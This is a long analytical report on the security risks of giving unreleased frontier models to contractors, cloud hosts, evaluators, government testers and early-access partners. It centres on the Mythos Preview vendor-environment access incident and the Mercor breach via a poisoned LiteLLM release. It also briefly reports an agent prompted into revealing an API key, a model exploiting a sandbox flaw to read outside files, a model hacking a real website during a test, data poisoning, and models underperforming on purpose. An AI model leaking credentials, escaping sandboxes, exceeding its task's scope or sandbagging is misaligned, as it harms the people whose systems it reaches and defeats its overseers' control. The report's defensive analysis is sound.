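# Sharing unreleased AI models with contractors, cloud providers and testers: the supply-chain risk

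## Who outside the laboratory gets an unreleased model

Frontier developers, or laboratories, are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A new model usually spends weeks or months inside the company before the public can use it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

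People outside the company that develops a model may also work with it before its release. A third party is any outside organisation or person to whom the developer gives access to its models, data or systems. "Unreleased" means only that the developer has not made the model generally available, so it covers half-trained versions as well as finished models that a few chosen customers already use. OpenAI's contracts with outside testers similarly define "Non-Public Models" to include every version and snapshot that the general public cannot yet use, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

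Each third party is a possible route to the model for an attacker. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker reaches a target through a supplier, contractor or software component that the target trusts. The Pentagon's 2026 "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic concerns a different situation, in which the developer is the supplier. ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that the court upheld the label in September.

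### Weights and keys

How much of a model an outsider can expose depends on whether they hold its weights or only have API access. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer, or train it further for another purpose. A user with API access sends requests over a network through the developer's interface and receives answers, but never receives the weights. The developer identifies which account is making a request by its API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software.

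A stolen key can do a lot of damage, but replacing the key stops the theft, which is not possible with a copied set of weights. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal the key, then spent three weeks running up usage worth about $600,000. METR (2026) explained that it had missed the traffic partly because its ordinary tests also consume huge volumes, and partly because the developer had donated the credits, so no bill was growing. The key gave access only to public models, and METR replaced it once it had traced the problem.

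### The outside parties and what they hold

Data contractors supply the large amounts of human judgement that training needs. Anthropic works with data work platforms whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models partly on information from outside partners and human trainers, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. These contractors hold training data that shows fairly well what the developer is trying to teach the model. Workers who compare answers may also see output from a model still in training.

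Few AI developers own enough computers, so cloud hosts provide them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic needs continuing access to computing from partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that works from company filings, puts one agreement with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. A model runs only on machines that have its weights loaded, so a host that runs one has the weights on its premises, whether or not its staff are permitted to access them.

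Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer that test a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names several besides METR, including Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. Developers test their own models extensively, but they work under commercial pressure and have blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside evaluators add independent methods and specialised expertise, among other benefits. OpenAI has given evaluators early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development), some of its own test results and, in several cases, the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. That reasoning can reveal that a model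 is underperforming on purpose.

The evaluator METR sorts the data it holds into four classes, from least to most sensitive. The first is material it has already published. The second is keys to public models and unpublished results about them. The third is keys to non-public models, to models without their production safeguards and to hidden chains of thought, along with the output of private models. The fourth is business secrets such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise that began in February 2026. A thief who obtained the data in the third class during that exercise might have been able to reach the best models of all four companies.

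Early-access customers get a model before everyone else, either because the developer wants to see it in real use or because the customers need a head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners to give them a head start on defensive cybersecurity work, having decided that the jump in capability was too large for general release. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI introduced what it called "partnership-based model sharing" for GPT-2. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts this history. It comes from RUSI, the British defence and security institute where Hurel and colleagues also wrote their framework. Early-access customers normally hold an API key, though a few have held the model's weights.

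Governments test models for dangers to national security. Developers have a reason to let them, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified and a company cannot write a good test for a weapon whose details it is not allowed to know. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI has access to the models and holds its test results, and evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part. Government staff can leak access by accident, as a staffer of the Department of Government Efficiency did in July 2025 with at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*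 (2025).

Unlike the other outside parties, software suppliers are usually not meant to see the model, but their programs run inside the developer's systems alongside the model and its data. Developers need these suppliers because no company writes all of its own code. Much of the software is open source and shared by the whole industry. AI Frontiers notes that fixing a bug in a common Python library helps every competitor equally, so each company would prefer that another did the work.

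### Depth of access, safeguards and test environments

A key and a set of weights are the two ends of a scale. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts in a project that Google supported, divide evaluators' access into three depths:

- Black-box access lets the tester send queries and read the outputs, with only basic documentation.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it could have written, or the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it a little further on the tester's own data. Fuller documentation comes with it.
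- White-box access opens everything: weights, architecture, training data, the activity inside the network as it computes, and the developer's internal findings.

Deeper access can reveal problems that black-box testing misses. A black-box tester can try only a limited number of inputs, and human biases affect which ones they choose. Stephen Casper and other researchers, whom Hurel and colleagues cite, argue that a tester who knows nothing about a model's design may also misjudge what caused an output. But each deeper level of access gives outsiders more of the developer's property. Because both points are right, the debate tends to be about particular tests and testers.

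Access also varies by safeguards, so two people with the same black-box access can have models that differ greatly in what they will do. Public models have filters and are trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers often give testers a version with reduced safeguards, meaning that some or all of this protection is off. They do this because a tester can't tell whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to try. The most extreme version is a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI describes as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. NIST says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

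Two of Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations may use Mythos directly. A stolen key to Mythos is therefore more useful to a criminal than a stolen key to Fable. METR puts keys to models with disabled safeguards in its third class, even when the model itself is public.

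A vendor environment is a computer system set up for outside companies to work on a developer's models, separate from the service that paying customers use. After reports in April 2026 that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview, people familiar with the matter traced the activity to an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*.

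A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems, which is important when testers ask the model to hack something. Sandboxes have flaws, like other software. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw and read files beyond its environment. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low in severity.

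### Four kinds of harm

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of evaluator access into seven categories, but four broader kinds of harm cover most cases.

Stealing a model means copying its weights, which requires access to them. The obvious outsiders to consider are cloud hosts, white-box testers and any customer who has received a copy. In January 2024 an employee of one such customer posted a model from the French company Mistral online.

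Using a model without authorisation is much easier than stealing its weights. An intruder with a stolen key or a borrowed login can run the model without copying the weights. The Mythos Preview episode is an example. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a small group that had been using the model since its launch with help from a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group had not used it for cyberattacks.

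An outsider could also tamper with the model instead of taking it. For instance, a data contractor's worker could slip corrupted examples into a training set. In a 2023 study that AI Frontiers cites, researchers needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to manipulate the output of a model trained to follow instructions. This was an experiment on a model far weaker than today's, so the number is a poor guide to what a saboteur would need now. It does suggest that a saboteur would not need to control the whole dataset.

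A model can also do harm itself while it runs in a partner's system, without any thief or saboteur. In the summer of 2026, Irregular was testing OpenAI models on hacking puzzles in an environment that was supposed to be offline. A configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and the made-up name of one target happened to match a real domain. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

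### Two early leaks

Outside access had led to a leak well before 2026. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, so that they could study the models' faults. Within about a week a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. This was the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

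A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company's strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds, because the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

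A harsher letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the US Senate (2023), signed by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that June, said Meta should have expected LLaMA to leak. The senators also criticized the model's weak safeguards, noting that LLaMA would write a note in which a scammer poses as someone's son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. They acknowledged that having the full model allows some kinds of research that are difficult with a closed system. Their most useful question was whether Meta had considered other ways of working with researchers, such as offering an API or running the model in its own sandbox. Meta had vetted people to some extent, but once it sent out the files, its control over them depended on every recipient keeping them private.

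Mistral shared its model with a much smaller group. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. On one benchmark the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading system. People began to guess that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on weaker computers.

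Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed the guess in a post on X that VentureBeat quoted. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had hurriedly retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers, and had distributed "quite openly". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model but did not prevent people from downloading it. Mensch appears not to have asked for the files to be removed. Instead, he commented under the uploader's post that they "might consider attribution".

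## Claude Mythos Preview: use by outsiders through a contractor's environment

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen partners use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It restricted the model because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software) across every major operating system and web browser, and it could also write exploits, the attacks that use such flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training set it to work overnight and woke to complete, working exploits, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives further examples, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating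 system OpenBSD and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser.

Press reports often gave the size of Glasswing as 40 companies, but that number leaves out the named launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. With them, the programme had about 50 members at the start. Some members probably had the model before the public heard of it on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post critical of the company, cites Anthropic's own risk documentation as evidence that launch partners received Mythos well before that date.

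### The account Bloomberg's source gave

Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, on 21 April, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's reporters learned this from documents and from one person, who asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal. The group also gave them screenshots and a live demonstration. The evidence that outsiders were using Mythos Preview was therefore good from the beginning, but the explanation of how they got in and what they did there depended on one person's account. Longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* suggest that this person was also the contractor whose access the group used. If so, the source had a reason to make the episode sound harmless.

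The forum was a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members hunted for information about unreleased models. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name for security reasons. That work gave the source permission to use some of Anthropic's models and evaluation software. The group still did not know where to find Mythos Preview, so they guessed its location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models, which they knew from a recent data breach at Mercor, a training-data company that works with several leading developers.

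Guessing where a company hosts a model should not be enough to use it. Either the system must have accepted the contractor's existing permission for a model that permission was never meant to cover, or the group must have had another credential that the source did not mention.

According to the source, the group stuck to tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. The source also said the group could access many other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access to Mythos, but this claim repeated Bloomberg's reporting from two days earlier and may already have been out of date.

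### What Anthropic confirmed in April

On 22 April, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through one of its third-party vendor environments, and had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. In that statement, Anthropic did not confirm the guess, the link to Mercor or the claim about other unreleased models.

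Later coverage gives differing accounts of how the group got access. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor's worker got in alone and then gave colleagues access. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, said the users had reportedly just changed a model name. It is also unclear whether the person still had the job. The Next Web describes the person as "currently employed" at the contractor, while Bloomberg, at least in the extracts, says the person had performed contract work.

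All of these articles draw on Bloomberg, so their differences more likely come from loose paraphrase than from new evidence. The differences still matter for preventing a repeat, because a login shared among friends needs a different fix from a permission that covers too many models.

### The outcome, published in August

Anthropic published findings in the Risk Report it released on 14 August 2026. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used it on models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route was open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable through it for roughly two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route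 the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the same document, adds that the flaw was in a data-collection platform and that the access ran through the vendor environment.

Anthropic does not name the Discord group in either account. But both accounts involve the same model, the same month and a vendor environment, and the two weeks of exposure match the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. They very probably describe the same incident. If so, the August findings add that more than one contractor took part and that they had obtained a key by exploiting a flaw, which is harder to describe as curiosity than a lucky guess by someone with a valid login. They could have used both the key and the guess, since a person with a key still has to know what to request.

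The two accounts partly support the claim about other unreleased models. The contractors used models they were not supposed to use, and the route was open before it gave access to Mythos Preview, so it must have given access to other models. Neither account makes clear whether those models were unreleased.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk of harm low, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document. Thezvi accepts that nobody is likely to have used the access for biological weapons and worries more about distillation, which means training another model on a better model's answers. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack starts at around 10,000 transcripts, according to ai.rud.is. Reaching that in two weeks would take about 700 requests a day, which a few hobbyists typing by hand would not manage. A script with an API key could,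 though the pattern ought to be obvious in the logs. A September threat report from Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Mythos in the cases it covered, from December 2025 to August 2026, but that is a general statement about the company's investigations and does not mention the contractors.

The same part of the Risk Report also discloses that when the contractors reached Mythos Preview, it was running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. This was normal for the platform. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers ran on none of the traffic from Anthropic's human feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers, and Anthropic now thinks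 that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

To check for misuse, Anthropic used another Claude model to review the human side of all those conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about past use, but less so about how well the company understood its own exposure, because Anthropic admits that its previous Risk Report, in February, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A malicious worker could have talked to a powerful model without biological filters even without the flaw in the data-collection platform, which only gave the contractors access to a better model.

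### Which controls would have broken the chain

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that person may have what they requested. A system should check both for every request. The contractors got past both checks, and each needs a different fix.

A credential that belongs to one person, works only on that person's device and expires within hours would have made it hard for a contractor to let friends in, though it would have done little to stop the contractor. Anthropic already uses controls of this kind to guard model weights, including, according to ai.rud.is, hardware security keys, device authorisation and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Nobody took the weights in April. The company had protected them far better than it had protected use of the model, which is valuable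 to an intruder when the model's danger lies in what it can do for its user. Hardware keys for 50,000 feedback workers would be expensive, but there is no obvious reason why that many people should be able to reach Mythos Preview.

The most useful control would have been a separate permission for each model, denied by default. A worker hired to rate one model could then send requests only to that model, and anyone who correctly guessed where another model was hosted would get only an error message. The information from the Mercor breach would not have helped anyone reach that other model. But if the stolen key belonged to the data-collection platform rather than to a person, it may have carried whatever permissions the platform needed to serve all its projects. Anthropic would then have had to narrow the platform's own key as well, for example by issuing a different one for each project.

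Alerts are harder to get right. The group chose dull tasks to look like ordinary users, and a filter that scans for hacking requests would have passed a prompt about a simple website. But they could not disguise that an account with no business using Mythos Preview was using it every day. Summer Fowler, quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), asks for logs that would show this, recording which model people used and why, as well as who got in. Comparing requests over time also helps. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use customers' stolen keys and caught several of them only this way. Heavy normal traffic helped to hide the theft of METR's key, and a platform with 133 million exchanges has the same problem on a larger scale.

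Prompt revocation is the control that Anthropic can show it had, since it cut off access ninety minutes after learning of the exposure. Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks by then, so the response took less than 1% of the time the model was reachable, and halving it would have made no practical difference. Anthropic did not know about the exposure during those two weeks, and it found out from an outsider. Earlier revocation could have helped only if the contractor's job had in fact ended. IANS recommends that developers treat contractors' departures from a preview programme as strictly as they would for production systems.

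### From about 50 partners to about 200

On 2 June, Anthropic said it was extending official access through Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, on top of the original 50 or so. They are in more than 15 countries and include power, water and healthcare providers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, the company estimates that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A US export order on 12 June then forced the company to shut off its Mythos models for most users, though some American partners kept the preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

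Every extra partner is another organisation an attacker could break into. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even with only the first 40 companies, thousands of people probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen".

Suppose that each partner has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that lets an outsider use the model, and that the partners' chances are independent. The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has published a measured rate. The chance that one partner gets through the year safely is 0.99, and the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

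chance of at least one compromise = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Partners | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Expected number of compromised partners |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 50 | just under 40% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |

For 200 partners to carry the same 33% risk as 40, each would have to be about five times safer, with a yearly risk of 0.2%. Anthropic's entry requirements may help. But a water utility will usually have a smaller security team than Apple, so the later partners are unlikely to be safer than the earlier ones.

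The partners' risks are not independent. Partners use the same cloud hosts, the same software and often the same contractors, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. If the 200 partners fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group depends on a single supplier with a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one compromise that year drops from 87% to 18%. But each failure exposes ten organisations, so the expected number of compromised partners is still two.

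The sum also leaves out the outsiders who gained access to the model. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which were not in the count of 40 or 200 because Anthropic uses them to build its models, while Glasswing lets other people use a model. A developer could vet every partner perfectly and still lose control of the model through a company that is not on the partner list.

### What the partners found, and what it is worth

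The benefits of sharing the model are large, though most of the numbers come from Anthropic. By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's case is the most convincing because it announced the number itself, after fixing the flaws. Tom's Hardware points out that some older models can find many of the same bugs, but more slowly.

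Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. About 91% of the ones they checked were real flaws, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic estimates that by then it had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

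In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a reasonable answer on the patches. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, most of that time still lay ahead in May, and publishing details sooner would help attackers. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to send reports more slowly. The 75 is therefore an early number and probably too low. Schneier's complaint about the details is harder to answer, because nobody outside can check how serious a flaw was until it is public.

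Slow patching also makes a leak more dangerous, because an intruder with a stolen key could use the model to rediscover flaws that have been found but not fixed. In May, at least 450 of the serious bugs that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed, as far as it could tell. An intruder who broke into a partner's bug tracker could learn about unfixed flaws without using the model.

However, no one has found any harm done by the April outsiders. Lindner argued that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but a state's hackers would have had good reasons to stay quieter than the April group, which gave demonstrations to reporters. Anthropic's log review covers only one route through one kind of vendor, so it cannot rule out his claim.

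The harm from a leak also depends on how long the model stays ahead of those available elsewhere. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. According to ai.rud.is in August, the openly available GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic still offered by invitation only. On either view, Glasswing gives defenders a head start of months. An early leak shortens that head start but doesn't undo the fixes partners have already made.

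On this evidence, sharing Mythos Preview with the partners was worth the risk. Cancelling Glasswing would have deprived defenders of thousands of discoveries, and it would not have kept the April outsiders out, since they came in through the feedback vendors. The case for sharing the model gets weaker as the programme grows. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will eventually need tools this strong. If 200,000 had access, the same illustrative 1% rate would mean about 2,000 compromises a year, so a list of trusted partners would protect very little. Most of the protection would have to come from safeguards on the model itself. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet made those safeguards strong enough.

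## Mercor: a breach at a training-data contractor

The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview guessed the model's location partly from data stolen from Mercor, according to Bloomberg's source. Mercor recruits people to train AI models. It began in 2023 as a hiring tool and now has nearly five million registered "experts", including doctors, lawyers, engineers and journalists. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta was one until the breach. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

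### What a supplier's files reveal

Workers on these platforms write difficult prompts, check a model's reasoning and grade its answers, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. For a legal project, a laboratory might want hard questions about contracts, each with a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain and how much each is worth. During training, answers that satisfy the rubric get higher scores, and the model's weights are adjusted to make such answers more likely. Someone who reads the rubric therefore learns quite precisely what the laboratory wants the model to do.

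Workers' instructions reveal more, because they explain how to handle borderline cases, such as when a model should refuse a request. Project names and staffing show which skills the laboratory is working on. One freelancer told bianet that the workforce on a leading laboratory's project had tripled while the client cut the time allowed for each task. She thought the client wanted to keep tasks from sitting idle and make workers compete for them. A competitor might also take the increase in staff as a sign of the laboratory's priorities. Mercor's project tools can include Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to help pages cited in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Some of this material may therefore be in chat logs and shared documents, which are harder to guard than a single database.

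Training methods are a more valuable secret than datasets because they are harder for competitors to copy, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That seems right for a complete set of instructions. A single instruction sheet is less secret, since many freelancers have read it, and it goes out of date as models improve. But a thief who copies a supplier's whole archive can compare several laboratories' projects, which an ordinary worker can't do.

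### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attackers reached Mercor through two pieces of open-source software, first Trivy and then LiteLLM. Developers use Trivy to scan their code for known security flaws. LiteLLM is a library that lets an application send requests to more than 100 AI models through one interface. A hacking group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy when LiteLLM's developers ran it on their code.

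In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) blame three weaknesses in the automated system that tested and published their software. It downloaded the scanner Trivy without pinning it to a version that someone had already checked. It ran every step in one shared environment. That environment also held the permanent credentials for publishing releases, so the compromised scanner could read them.

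The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious releases of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who inspected the code there would have found nothing wrong. The malware searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In the second release, the malware ran every time Python started, even if the program did not use LiteLLM.

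Mercor was one of the companies that installed a poisoned release of LiteLLM. The laboratories whose projects Mercor handled had no say in how LiteLLM ran its security scans, and they may not have known that Mercor used LiteLLM.

### The date and the two and a half hours

The attackers published the first malicious release on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), the first company to report the malware to PyPI, puts the second release 13 minutes later. The Next Web gives the date as 27 March, probably confusing LiteLLM with Telnyx, another Python package. Datadog Security Labs reports that the same campaign hit Telnyx on the 27th.

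Reports also disagree about how long people could install the releases. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and many news articles repeated this. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI is the registry that imposed the quarantine and keeps the logs. By PyPI's timeline, 40 minutes is too short, because the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

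In those two and a half hours, users downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version. There were far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* gives a similar scale, but it is an AI-generated summary and weak evidence for an exact count.

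PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes a computer refuse any package published within a set period, such as the last three days. It would have blocked both malicious releases. PyPI acknowledges that a cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so users need a way to let those through. Somebody also has to examine each new release before the waiting period ends. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users. If everyone waited three days, PyPI would depend more on researchers who scan new packages. Waiting is still clearly the better choice for a company that holds several laboratories' secrets, and Mercor had little to gain from running a version of LiteLLM that was less than three hours old.

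### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Mercor acknowledged the breach at the end of March and was the first organisation to publicly say it was a victim of the campaign, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected workers on 25 June, Mercor said an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

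The intruder therefore still had access almost six days after PyPI quarantined the malware. Quarantining a package stops new infections, but the attackers keep any passwords they have already collected, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but the dates suggest either that some stolen credentials kept working for days or that the intruder had used them to set up another way in.

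The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a smaller claim of "hundreds of gigabytes" on the group's website. Security researchers think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. That would explain how TeamPCP's malware led to a ransom demand from Lapsus$.

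Mercor has not published the four-terabyte figure, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's finding. Mercor's public statements on the investigation give no total. Lapsus$ was trying to sell the data, so it had a reason to exaggerate the amount. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had real Mercor data, but they are poor evidence of how much it had.

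In June, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its experts had sensitive information affected, that no employee data was involved and that it had no evidence of fraud. These statements are compatible with a large theft. A lawsuit filed by Lisa Gill puts the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, which would be about 0.8% of five million. Video also takes up a lot of space. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold about 6,000 half-hour interviews.

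The user database is harder to reconcile with a small number of victims. The 211 gigabytes Lapsus$ claimed to have could hold about 42 kilobytes, or several pages of text, on each of five million people. But Mercor's statement covers only "sensitive" information, so it could be true even if the intruder took names and work histories from many more accounts.

Mercor also described the effect on customers' information as very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. This is a good reason to expect less damage, but screenshots of contractors' computers may be an exception. Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that the stolen data included such screenshots, and that Mercor monitored the computers and shared the results with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). If so, a screenshot taken while a contractor worked on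 a laboratory's platform could show the laboratory's instructions, even though Mercor never hosted them.

The breach does seem to have exposed at least one kind of customer information, since the Discord group learned the format of Anthropic's model addresses from it. That detail would look unimportant in a list of stolen files, so Mercor could have judged in good faith that the effect on Anthropic was very limited and still have missed how useful the detail was to someone who already had access.

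By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach. The plaintiffs accuse the company of poor security, using interview recordings to train AI models, mishandling background checks, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor disputes these claims and calls them speculative.

### Meta left and the other laboratories stayed

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its data but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment when The Next Web wrote about the breach on 4 April, although that article lists the company among those investigating.

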